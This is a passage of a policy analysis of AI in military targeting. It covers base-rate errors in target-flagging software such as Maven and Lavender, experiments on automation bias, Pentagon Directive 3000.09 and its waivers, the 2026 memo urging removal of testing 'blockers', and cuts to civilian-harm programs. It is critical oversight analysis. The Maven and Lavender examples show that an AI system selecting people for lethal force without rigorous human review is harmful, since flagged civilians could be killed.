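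Public accounts of Maven mostly describe this sort of detection of vehicles, ships and unnamed people. Israel's Lavender comes closer to selecting individuals. Israeli forces used it in Gaza to search large databases of suspected combatants, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). A system of this kind starts with a population and looks for the few people who fit its criteria, which creates a statistical problem even when the software is very accurate.

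### A hypothetical search among 10,000 people

In a hypothetical district, drones and phone records cover 10,000 people, 10 of whom are lawful targets. A classifier, software that sorts cases into categories, is right about 99 percent of the targets and 99 percent of everyone else. On average, it flags 9.9 of the 10 targets and wrongly flags about 100 of the other 9,990 people. Only about 9 percent of the roughly 110 people flagged are lawful targets.

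The outcome then depends on the people who review the flags. In this table they never reject a real target, which probably overstates their accuracy.

| Share of false flags that reviewers reject | Real targets left | Other people left | Share of remaining flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Half | 9.9 | 50.0 | 17% |
| 80% | 9.9 | 20.0 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 1.0 | 91% |

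Reviewers who catch four out of five mistakes would still leave two wrong people on the list for every right one. They would have to catch nearly all the mistakes to make the list reliable.

The problem is that the targets are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were lawful targets, the same classifier would produce 990 correct flags and 90 false ones, so 92 percent of its flags would be correct before anyone reviewed them. This is one reason software that does well against vehicles on an enemy army's front line could do badly in a town where a few militants live among civilians.

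Commanders could require a higher score before the software flags anyone. That would reduce false flags, but the software would also miss more real targets. Kahn and colleagues think this choice was the real issue with Lavender. They judge that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

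A second, independent source of evidence would help much more. If it also had a 1 percent error rate, and the military kept only the people whom both sources flagged, about 91 percent of the flags would be correct. This works only if the two sources' errors are unrelated. An analyst who reviews the same video that misled the software may make the same mistake, and so may a second program that uses the same phone records.

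A flag also does not have to lead to an attack. A person picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a target, while a flagged person has about a 1 in 11 chance. That is a great improvement for analysts deciding whom to watch next, but it would be indefensible as grounds for killing someone. The consequences of a flag therefore depend largely on whether the people who receive the list treat the names on it as leads to investigate or as confirmed targets.

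### Experiments on automation bias

Little direct evidence exists on whether soldiers trust a machine's advice too much, a tendency called automation bias. Kahn and colleagues say their study provides the first direct experimental evidence from a military population.

In May 2025, researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets' results with those of 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

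In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the features themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, and the public 9.0 percent. These figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, according to the researchers' statistical model.

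The cadets were about half as likely to be misled. They were also better at the task, answering 77 percent of practice questions correctly against 52 percent for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores. They suggest that military education and training in AI may explain it, though the study's design could not prove this.

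Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The adviser described as extensively tested was no more likely to be right in the experiment. Kahn and colleagues see the difference as well-calibrated trust, but it would be only if the description were informative. A reassuring label from a manufacturer or a headquarters might have the same effect on an analyst.

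An earlier experiment produced far more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put 135 people through a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A humanoid robot, either physically present or on a screen, randomly agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they then chose whether to fire a missile.

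When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases. Their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72 percent to 53.8 percent, close to chance. People who kept their identification had initially been more confident (66 out of 100) than those who reversed it (49).

The different tasks probably explain much of the gap between the two experiments. The cadets could look at the wing again, while participants in the drone simulation had only a fading memory, and nobody told them whether they had been right. Checking whether an object is a launcher is more like the cadets' task, but deciding whether a distant figure is a wanted man can be more like the drone simulation, because the analyst may have nothing to compare him with. However, Holbrook and colleagues did not try to copy real targeting procedures, in which analysts can ask for more evidence or wait.

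Studies outside the military suggest that knowledge and motivation affect how readily people follow wrong advice from AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), wrong advice misled 32.3 percent of participants with AI experience and 40.2 percent of those without it. Written explanations made the inexperienced participants follow wrong advice almost as often as right advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for this bias was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks than when paid online workers judged matters they had no stake in.

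Soldiers also distrust machines on some questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, no participant mentioned following the AI blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and a soldier who would reject a computer's moral advice might still believe it when it labels a truck as a launcher.

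In the experiments with the cadets and the simulated drone mission, participants gave their own answer before they received advice. An analyst who checks Maven's marks often sees the mark first and may never form a separate opinion. The experiments could therefore understate the problem, and they can't show whether real reviewers would reject half of the false flags in the hypothetical search or 99 percent of them.

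### Faster analysis or a formality

Officers who favor AI in targeting say it helps when there is too much information to analyze. Gen. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that his forces had often left information "on the floor" for lack of analysts (*AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, 2026). *What is the kill chain*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, gives a similar reason for investing in data-processing AI as well as weapons. Lt. Gen. David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. On this view, software does the searching and people have more time for judgment. This is consistent with the official promise that a human will always decide.

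The argument is strong where the old process was slow because people were copying coordinates between systems or looking through empty video. Removing that work doesn't take away any human judgment. Distrusting machines can also be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say its crew had rejected the ship's correct identification of the plane.

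Critics reply that militaries use the saved time for more strikes. They also doubt that a person at the end of the process can correct earlier errors. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes the kill chain as a series of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. An officer who sees a finished recommendation may not know that it depends on a doubtful match made three stages earlier. On its project page, also titled *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, the institute accuses militaries of "offloading life and death decisions to flawed technologies".

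The best historical evidence for the critics comes from the Patriot air defense system in Iraq in 2003. A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in an engagement that gave the operator less than ten seconds. The Army then put launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a further step before any missile was fired. Then a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18. According to ARI, the officer in charge had ordered the launchers to be ready, not to fire, and did not know or did not remember that making them ready would cause them to fire automatically. Air defense is an extreme case because an incoming missile leaves little time to act, while a strike on a man asleep in a house usually allows more.

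ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defense. It argues that people can't grasp a situation in under about three seconds and gain little from having more than seven. Those figures come partly from research on drivers taking over from automated cars. Five seconds may be enough to notice that what looked like a launcher is a school bus, but not to check whether a phone still belongs to the man who bought it.

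The published figures on speed don't settle the dispute. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that in an exercise called Scarlet Dragon, 20 soldiers using Maven handled a targeting workload that had taken about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The military then set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds for the whole group. If 20 soldiers shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which is very little time to decide whether to kill someone but might be enough for routine choices along the way.

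Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI in the war with Iran to send more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about 21 targets an hour. He later credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 14 an hour. Neither figure includes the number of reviewers or the time they took, so the rates don't show how closely officers examined each target.

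Manson says that outsiders would need to know how long the military spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to check each target. Maven could probably supply much of this information, since she reports that it tags every piece of data and that headquarters can follow what operators do. The Pentagon has not released such records, and even the number of strikes in which Maven's algorithms helped is still classified.

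If the commanders are right, reviewers should spend the saved time on harder cases, look for evidence from sources other than the one behind the flag, and take at least as much care when the list gets longer. If the critics are right, reviewers will spend less time on each case as the number of flags rises, and they will approve the same share of flags even when the software is used on unfamiliar terrain and makes more mistakes.

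The share of recommendations that reviewers reject is hard to interpret on its own. A reviewer who approves 98 percent of them may have excellent software or may no longer be checking. The military could find out which by planting errors in exercises, such as a decoy launcher, a stale address or the phone of someone already in custody, without telling reviewers which cases were false. If reviewers caught 99 of 100 planted errors under wartime pressure, the commanders' account would be credible. If they caught 50, a person would still be approving every strike, but in a search like the one among 10,000 people, five out of six names on the approved list would be wrong.

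## Rules on human judgment over the use of force

The Pentagon's published policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest publicly known version took effect in January 2023.

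The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Its glossary defines "operator" and "operating state" but not "appropriate" or "judgment". The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop". Requiring one would conflict with its approval process for autonomous weapon systems, which it defines as systems that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator".

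A commander can therefore exercise the judgment before launch. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, an Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that a trained and certified staff satisfies the requirement by planning a lawful engagement. He quotes Joseph Chapa, formerly the Air Force's chief AI ethics officer, who says that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop." Deveraux wants the Pentagon to write down that such planning is sufficient, with rules on who may authorize a launch, against which kinds of target, and who answers for mistakes.

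This approach suits a weapon sent against warships in open water, where little will change between planning and attack. It is less suitable for a manhunt, because the staff can establish in advance who the wanted man is and where he is likely to be, but not whether the person who later walks out of the house is him.

Deveraux finds that the directive regulates the development of weapons strictly but gives little guidance on their use. Operators must have training, a display they can understand, and a clear way to switch functions on and off. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't specify how many independent sources must support an identification. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch argues that a person can exercise real judgment only with adequate training, information,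 time and procedures. An officer with an excellent display but only four seconds per target might satisfy the directive without meeting that standard.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer the weapon to its target. The operator must keep control over the choice of the individual target or "specific target group". For example, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model do not.

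| Weapon and use | Class under the directive | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Software marks a truck, a crew member selects it, and a missile homes in on it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| An officer selects one column of tanks, and loitering munitions attack the tanks in it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A loitering munition attacks any tank of a given model that it finds in a valley | Autonomous | Yes |
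| A ship's gun fires by itself at incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | Autonomous, supervised, defensive | No |
| A gun at a base fires by itself at people who approach | Autonomous | Yes |

Targeted killing is hard to classify under this scheme. Suppose an officer selects a man by name, and an armed drone searches a village for his face and attacks when it finds a match. The officer has selected an individual, which suggests a semi-autonomous weapon. But the directive defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target" for engagement, and here the software identifies him, which suggests an autonomous one.

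The second reading is more convincing. The directive counts homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous only if crews use tactics that make it likely the seeker will find nothing but the chosen targets. That condition would be hard to meet in a street full of other men. Still, no published Pentagon ruling on such a case is known, and a program office that preferred the first reading could try to avoid the senior review.

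A weapon's class also depends on how the military intends to use it. A drone with software capable of choosing targets can still count as semi-autonomous if none of its modes is intended for that purpose. Combatant commanders, including SOCOM's, may not use such a drone as an autonomous weapon, or modify it to become one, without specific approval. Outsiders would have trouble detecting a violation because the drone would look the same. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse these classes, which can lead to dangerous oversights when the military deploys a weapon.

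The directive excludes unarmed drones and any system that is not a weapon system. Software such as Maven, which nominates targets for people to approve, therefore seems to be exempt from the senior review, although it may shape a strike more than the missile does. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes extending the definition to any software that can select and engage targets through the weapons it commands. That would close part of the gap, but software that only lists targets for an officer would still fall outside the definition, even if the officer approved every one.

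### The senior review, the exemptions and the waiver

An autonomous weapon normally has to pass two reviews by senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

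In the first review, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and keeps each engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must break off the engagement or ask an operator for further input. The officials also need to see testing plans and a preliminary legal review.

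By the second review, the program must show that the weapon works under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to deceive it. Engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and the legal review must be complete.

Approval covers only the uses that the officials considered. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially, the weapon needs a new review before development and again before fielding. For example, a drone approved for attacks on Chinese destroyers would need a new review before it could be used against speedboats in the Caribbean. SOCOM has to submit its own weapons for review as the services do, because the directive gives its commander the same duties as a service secretary in design, testing and training.

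Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. A supervised weapon is exempt if it defends bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or drones against attack and fires only at materiel (equipment, not people). A second exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. No exemption allows an autonomous weapon to use lethal force against people, so a drone built to pick out and kill individuals by itself would need the senior review or a waiver.

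The deputy defense secretary can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver does not cover the paragraph on human judgment, so the weapon's designers would still have to allow for that judgment. However, three senior officials would not have to agree that the design does so. The current deputy, Stephen Feinberg, also supervises the manager of nearly all the military's drone programs, so he could be asked to waive the review for a program whose delays he was responsible for.

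It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used these procedures. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has still disclosed little about which weapons the policy has affected. The policy's strict requirements are therefore weak evidence that anyone has closely examined a particular weapon.

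### The January 2026 AI memo

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth sent commanders and senior officials a six-page AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Two months later, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) stated that the strategy had "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment.

The text of the January memo does not support that statement. Hegseth did not mention Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapon systems or human judgment in it, and he did not cancel any named policy. The directive also appears to have remained in force, since President Trump ordered an update of it in June and a Pentagon official cited it as current policy the same month. A secret change is possible because a classified annex accompanied the memo, but Human Rights Watch attributed the removal to the memo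 itself.

Hegseth could have removed the senior review requirement by memo, because the directive is department policy, not law, and the deputy secretary who signed it ranks below him. But the memo's general call for speed does not implicitly repeal a specific rule, and nothing in the memo allows a program manager to skip the review.

The concern behind the claim is better founded. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. He told the Pentagon's chief AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. That instruction could apply to the directive, particularly its passages on responsible AI, although the office of the under secretary for policy is responsible for the directive.

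Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, which on a literal reading includes the senior review. The under secretary for research and engineering, who set up the board, is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. Under the directive, he would have to cite an urgent military need and get a waiver from Feinberg. Hegseth attached no such condition to the board's powers. The board is not publicly known to have waived Directive 3000.09, and the memo doesn't specify whether the board's procedure or the directive's would prevail.

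The gap in the directive's coverage is also relevant to "Agent Network," another project in the memo, which is meant to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." The directive would probably not apply to agents that only advised people, but if the agents could send a drone to attack a target they had chosen, the drone and its software together would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

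### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update could bring the change that Human Rights Watch thought had already happened. By early December no new version was publicly known, and it was unclear whether Hegseth had met the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest that can be checked. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of a change to the directive, so Congress should learn of a new version even if the public does not.

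Trump did not tell Hegseth what to do with the human judgment rule. He wanted AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon that someone watches and can stop would meet that definition, which fits a human on the loop at least as well as a human in the loop. Trump also made commanders responsible for the lawful use of AI, but a commander can be responsible for an attack without having approved it.

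In a June 12 letter, Sen. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, asked Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyze the risks. He also suggested that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting the wrong people so that the host country would restrict American use of its bases or airspace. He requested answers by June 26. He had received none about a week after sending the letter, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

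Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. That argument is persuasive for failures that endanger the crew or make a mission fail. It is less persuasive for a weapon that reliably destroys its target but sometimes targets the wrong person, since the military may never learn of the mistake. Horowitz still wanted Congress to write the central role of human decisions into law.

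The Senate's defense authorization bill would write into law the directive's review process and a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, and take manual control. The military would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and log failures and near misses.

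Those records would help most with the problem of hurried approvals, because investigators could see what information an officer had when he decided. But the bill, like the directive, leaves "judgment" undefined, and supervision is an on-the-loop standard. Senators would forbid an AI decision outright only for nuclear weapons. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds.

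### What Bradley and Cooper promised

Senior commanders have promised more than the directive requires. On May 19, a moderator at a special operations conference in Tampa asked Adm. Bradley about using AI to find targets. Bradley answered that a person would always be "in the loop" when his forces used violence (White and Schogol, 2026, *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop’*). He also said that SOCOM does not let computers order or carry out lethal actions, and that it tests its AI tools before deploying them.

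Taken literally, this would rule out any SOCOM weapon that picks its own targets, including ones the directive would allow after a senior review. It is also firmer than Bradley's assurance to Congress that there is always a human in the kill chain. But he went on to explain the idea with a stone thrown from a sling, saying the thrower needs confidence that the stone will hit the intended target. A stone can't choose among targets, so the comparison leaves open whether he would consider an officer to be in the loop when the officer launches a weapon that searches for its own targets.

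Adm. Brad Cooper of Central Command made a narrower and clearer promise, quoted by Klippenstein, that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. The promise describes a human in the loop, at least for the strikes Cooper commanded in the war with Iran, but it does not cover the quality of the decision. NOTUS writes that early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A person deciding from the same bad data, perhaps with some automation bias as well, will often make the same error.

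The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS in June presented the promise as existing policy, saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this. A commander's promise binds his forces only as long as he, his successor and their superiors keep it, but a program manager building a weapon for use in ten years has to follow the directive, which permits weapons that would break the promise.

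Klippenstein's objection that such promises contradict the word "autonomous" holds only for weapons that choose their own targets. Militaries have good reason to want drones that are autonomous only in flight and search. CSIS reports that a typical strike in Ukraine with a single first-person-view drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. Software that did the flying and watching would free most of them and leave the decision to strike with the commander.

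Human control can conflict with finishing the mission when jamming cuts a drone's link to its crew. If the crew had already chosen a truck as the target, the drone can continue toward it and still count as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the truck is gone and the drone looks for another one, no person chooses the new target. Jamming is among the main reasons for giving drones autonomy, so commanders will feel pressure to allow that search.

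Klippenstein can also cite the Pentagon's own directive, which defines an "autonomous weapon system" as one that selects targets. But the directive does not define "autonomous warfare", the phrase in the Center's name.

His forecast that human approval will fade is more convincing than his argument from the word, and the forecast has support from people who favor the change. The CSIS analysts want the military to move people first to remote-control stations and "eventually onto the loop rather than in it". They expect software to make decisions across the whole kill chain, and warn that Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine. On their account, the United States should prepare to move past the stage described in Bradley and Cooper's promises.

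### The dispute with Anthropic

A company can also set limits on how the military uses its software. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude models, but the company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Arms Control Association, these safeguards were already in Anthropic's contract, and the Pentagon wanted to remove them. In the January memo, Hegseth had ordered that, within 180 days, contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use."

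Anthropic rejected the new terms. On February 27 Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a firm out of defense work. Human Rights Watch reports that the Pentagon then quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, a competitor that accepted the "any lawful use" language.

The Pentagon's position has some merit. Elected officials and the officers under them are accountable for how the country fights, and a supplier that can switch off a system in wartime or veto a mission has power that voters did not give it. In June, Trump ordered agencies to make sure that no company could disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on. He also told them to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against his AI policy, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year.

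"Lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because no American statute bans autonomous weapons and the human judgment rule is departmental policy. If an official waived the senior review, or Hegseth rewrote the directive, a use that the policy once forbade would still be lawful under the contract. Anthropic's terms would have applied despite such changes. This weakness is also the best argument for the Senate provision, which would put the rule in a statute and so require any lawful use to follow it.

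The limits that Anthropic defended did not rule out using Claude for targeting. The war with Iran began on February 28, the day after Hegseth's order, and American forces reportedly used Claude within Maven to identify priority targets and help select munitions. As long as people made the decisions to strike, that work did not violate the company's limit on fully autonomous weapons. An AI system that helps find a wanted man for an officer to approve as a target would not obviously violate it either.

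The dispute had reached court by May. Whether the designation still stood in early December is unclear.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. They decide by consensus, so the United States, Russia or any other member can block an agreement. Deveraux notes that they have struggled even to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons, although the United States has offered the one in Directive 3000.09.

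When delegates met in March 2026, they had a draft text that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Human Rights Watch urged them to strengthen it in response to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. It is unclear whether later meetings that year produced an agreement. Any treaty would have to be ratified before it bound anyone, and as of early December, no treaty in force specifically restricted autonomous weapons.

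The United States has long resisted a binding treaty, preferring existing law, national reviews like the one in the directive, and voluntary commitments. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which other states can endorse without taking on legal duties. Human Rights Watch criticizes such declarations for abstract talk of "responsibility" that can obscure what international law already requires. American officials object that rivals may ignore stricter rules. Some senior military leaders have said the United States may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service.

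A growing number of states want to regulate or ban autonomous weapons, but a treaty limited to those weapons would leave out much of the software used in a manhunt. It would not cover a program that ranks suspects for an officer to approve, because the program does not attack anyone by itself. The UN General Assembly set up separate discussions on military AI, held in Geneva in June, where Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Such a moratorium would directly affect Maven, and it would apply to a special operations center even if the center only found targets and did not build weapons to strike them.

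## Protection of civilians

Every American strike in a war must comply with the law of armed conflict, whatever software helps to plan it. The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target, choosing a smaller bomb or waiting for a street to empty. The United States never ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that contains this duty. But it accepts the relevant articles as customary law, which binds countries without a treaty, according to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*.

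### How the law applies to a targeted killing

In a war, a member of an enemy armed group is a lawful target because of his role, even when asleep. A civilian may be targeted only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in 2023, commanders are to presume that a person is a civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

Outside an armed conflict, human rights law is much stricter. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and officials may kill only as a last resort to protect life, as Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) explains. Force must be proportionate to the threat the person poses, and military advantage doesn't count. A planned killing will rarely pass this test, because officials who have time to plan one usually have time to attempt an arrest. The right to life also applies in wartime, but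 the rules on distinction and proportionality then help determine which killings are arbitrary.

The United States has long denied that its main human rights treaty binds it outside its territory. American officials who want to defend a killing abroad therefore have a strong reason to argue that it took place in an armed conflict.

Suppose a drone crew is looking for a man who plans bombings for an armed group. Software has linked a phone to him, and whoever is carrying it is in a pickup truck on a rural road with two other people.

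| Legal test | What the commander must decide | What AI might supply | What the output leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Is the planner in the truck, and does he still have that role? | A match between his file and a phone, voice or face | Whether someone else is carrying the phone, or he has left the group |
| Proportionality | Would the expected civilian deaths be excessive? | A count of passengers and an estimate of the blast | Who the passengers are, and how much his death would achieve |
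| Precautions | Could the crew make surer of the target or do less harm? | More camera angles and a forecast of his route | Whether to wait and risk losing him |
| Last resort, outside armed conflict | Is he about to kill someone, and could anyone capture him? | A prediction of his plans and places to stop the truck | Whether the threat is imminent and capture is impossible |

One error can affect several of these judgments. If the software misses a child lying on the back seat, the estimate of civilian deaths will be too low, and the commander will see less reason to wait. A match score alone doesn't settle a legal question. In the hypothetical search among 10,000 people, only about one flagged person in 11 was a real target, so a commander with no other evidence would have to treat a flagged person as a civilian.

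People also misidentify civilians without software. In April 2018, Americans conducting a drone strike in Somalia argued about how many passengers were in a truck and mistook a woman and a child for one adult man. They killed 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter in a second attack as they ran from the truck, according to The Intercept's *Pete Hegseth Is Gutting Pentagon Programs That Reduce Civilian Casualties*. The military announced that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians. The unit later investigated its own strike and concluded that it had followed its rules. Software that counted people reliably might have settled the argument about the passengers, but someone would still have had to decide whether to fire at two people running away.

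### What Verity Coyle asked for

On April 29, 2026, Hegseth promised Congress a command for autonomous warfare. Verity Coyle, deputy director of Human Rights Watch's crisis, conflict and arms division, responded that day to the planned command and to his policy of "maximum lethality", raising both distinction and proportionality. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, she called a sole focus on lethality "inherently incompatible with civilian protection." The article does not mention the Center, so her remarks are not evidence of the Center's purpose.

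Coyle wanted the United States to have guardrails that assess whether its actions are proportionate and "guarantee a distinction between civilians and combatants." She also asked governments to support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons and to regulate the military use of AI.

The guardrails go somewhat beyond existing law, which requires feasible efforts to identify civilians but cannot guarantee that they succeed. Coyle did not describe the procedures she had in mind. A guardrail could be a second officer who must confirm an identification or a program that blocks strikes near hospitals, and these would prevent different mistakes.

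Human Rights Watch has proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control, ban all autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate the rest. The ban on targeting people would cover a drone that searches a village for a wanted man's face, even if an officer had chosen the man. At least 129 countries supported negotiating a treaty in 2025, although the talks in Geneva had not produced one.

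Coyle argued that a treaty could work without the major powers because they had eventually followed the norms against landmines and cluster munitions. The American record on landmines only partly supports her argument. The United States never joined the mine ban treaty but did restrict its own use of antipersonnel mines, and then the Pentagon lifted that prohibition in 2025, according to Amnesty International USA's *Recommendations for FY27 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) Markup* (2026). The norm evidently influenced American policy even outside the treaty, but a new administration was able to abandon it.

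### The civilian harm mitigation system

The Pentagon had already built an organization to do some of what Coyle wanted. Airwars, a British group that tracks air strikes, estimated in 2021 that American operations since 2001 had killed more than 20,000 civilians in seven countries. Press investigations of mistaken strikes in Afghanistan and Syria added to the pressure for reform. In August 2022 the Pentagon published a plan to complete 133 actions by the end of September 2025.

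Congress required by law a department-wide policy on civilian casualties in 2018, and in 2022 it required the Pentagon to operate a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for this work, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*. The count comes from the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an advocacy group that employs the article's author.

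Civilian environment teams mapped where people lived and which hospitals, power lines and water systems they depended on. Other staff acted as "red teams", questioning the assumptions behind proposed targets. Assessment cells received reports of civilian deaths, investigated them and looked for patterns that might help prevent more. The Army was building a database to keep these records in a standard form.

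The Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC) also developed its own training on cognitive bias, such as the tendency to see what one expects to see, and required it in mission rehearsals and before deployments, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026). This training could help an analyst notice that he had accepted a weak identification because everyone in the room wanted to find the target.

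The system had serious problems before the cuts. Offices struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024. The Pentagon did not agree with GAO's recommendation to set goals and measures for judging the plan's effect. As a result, there is no good estimate of how many deaths the system prevented.

### The cuts in 2025 and 2026

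In February 2025, shortly after Hegseth took office, the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary each sent him options to eliminate or greatly reduce the center of excellence. The Army also proposed scrapping the 2022 plan and the policy that Congress had required. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law establishing the center of excellence. By April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision, but much of the system had stopped working.

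| Part of the system | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Center of excellence | 40 staff in January 2025 | 9 by the end of 2025 |
| Central Command's team | 10 people | 1 person |
| Staff across the military | More than 160 | About 10 percent of the original number |
| Steering committee | Seven meetings in two years | No meetings between December 2024 and September 2025 |
| Database of civilian harm | Due to open on October 1, 2025 | Army stopped funding it |
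| Army red team training | First new course in 2023 | Army stopped funding instructors |

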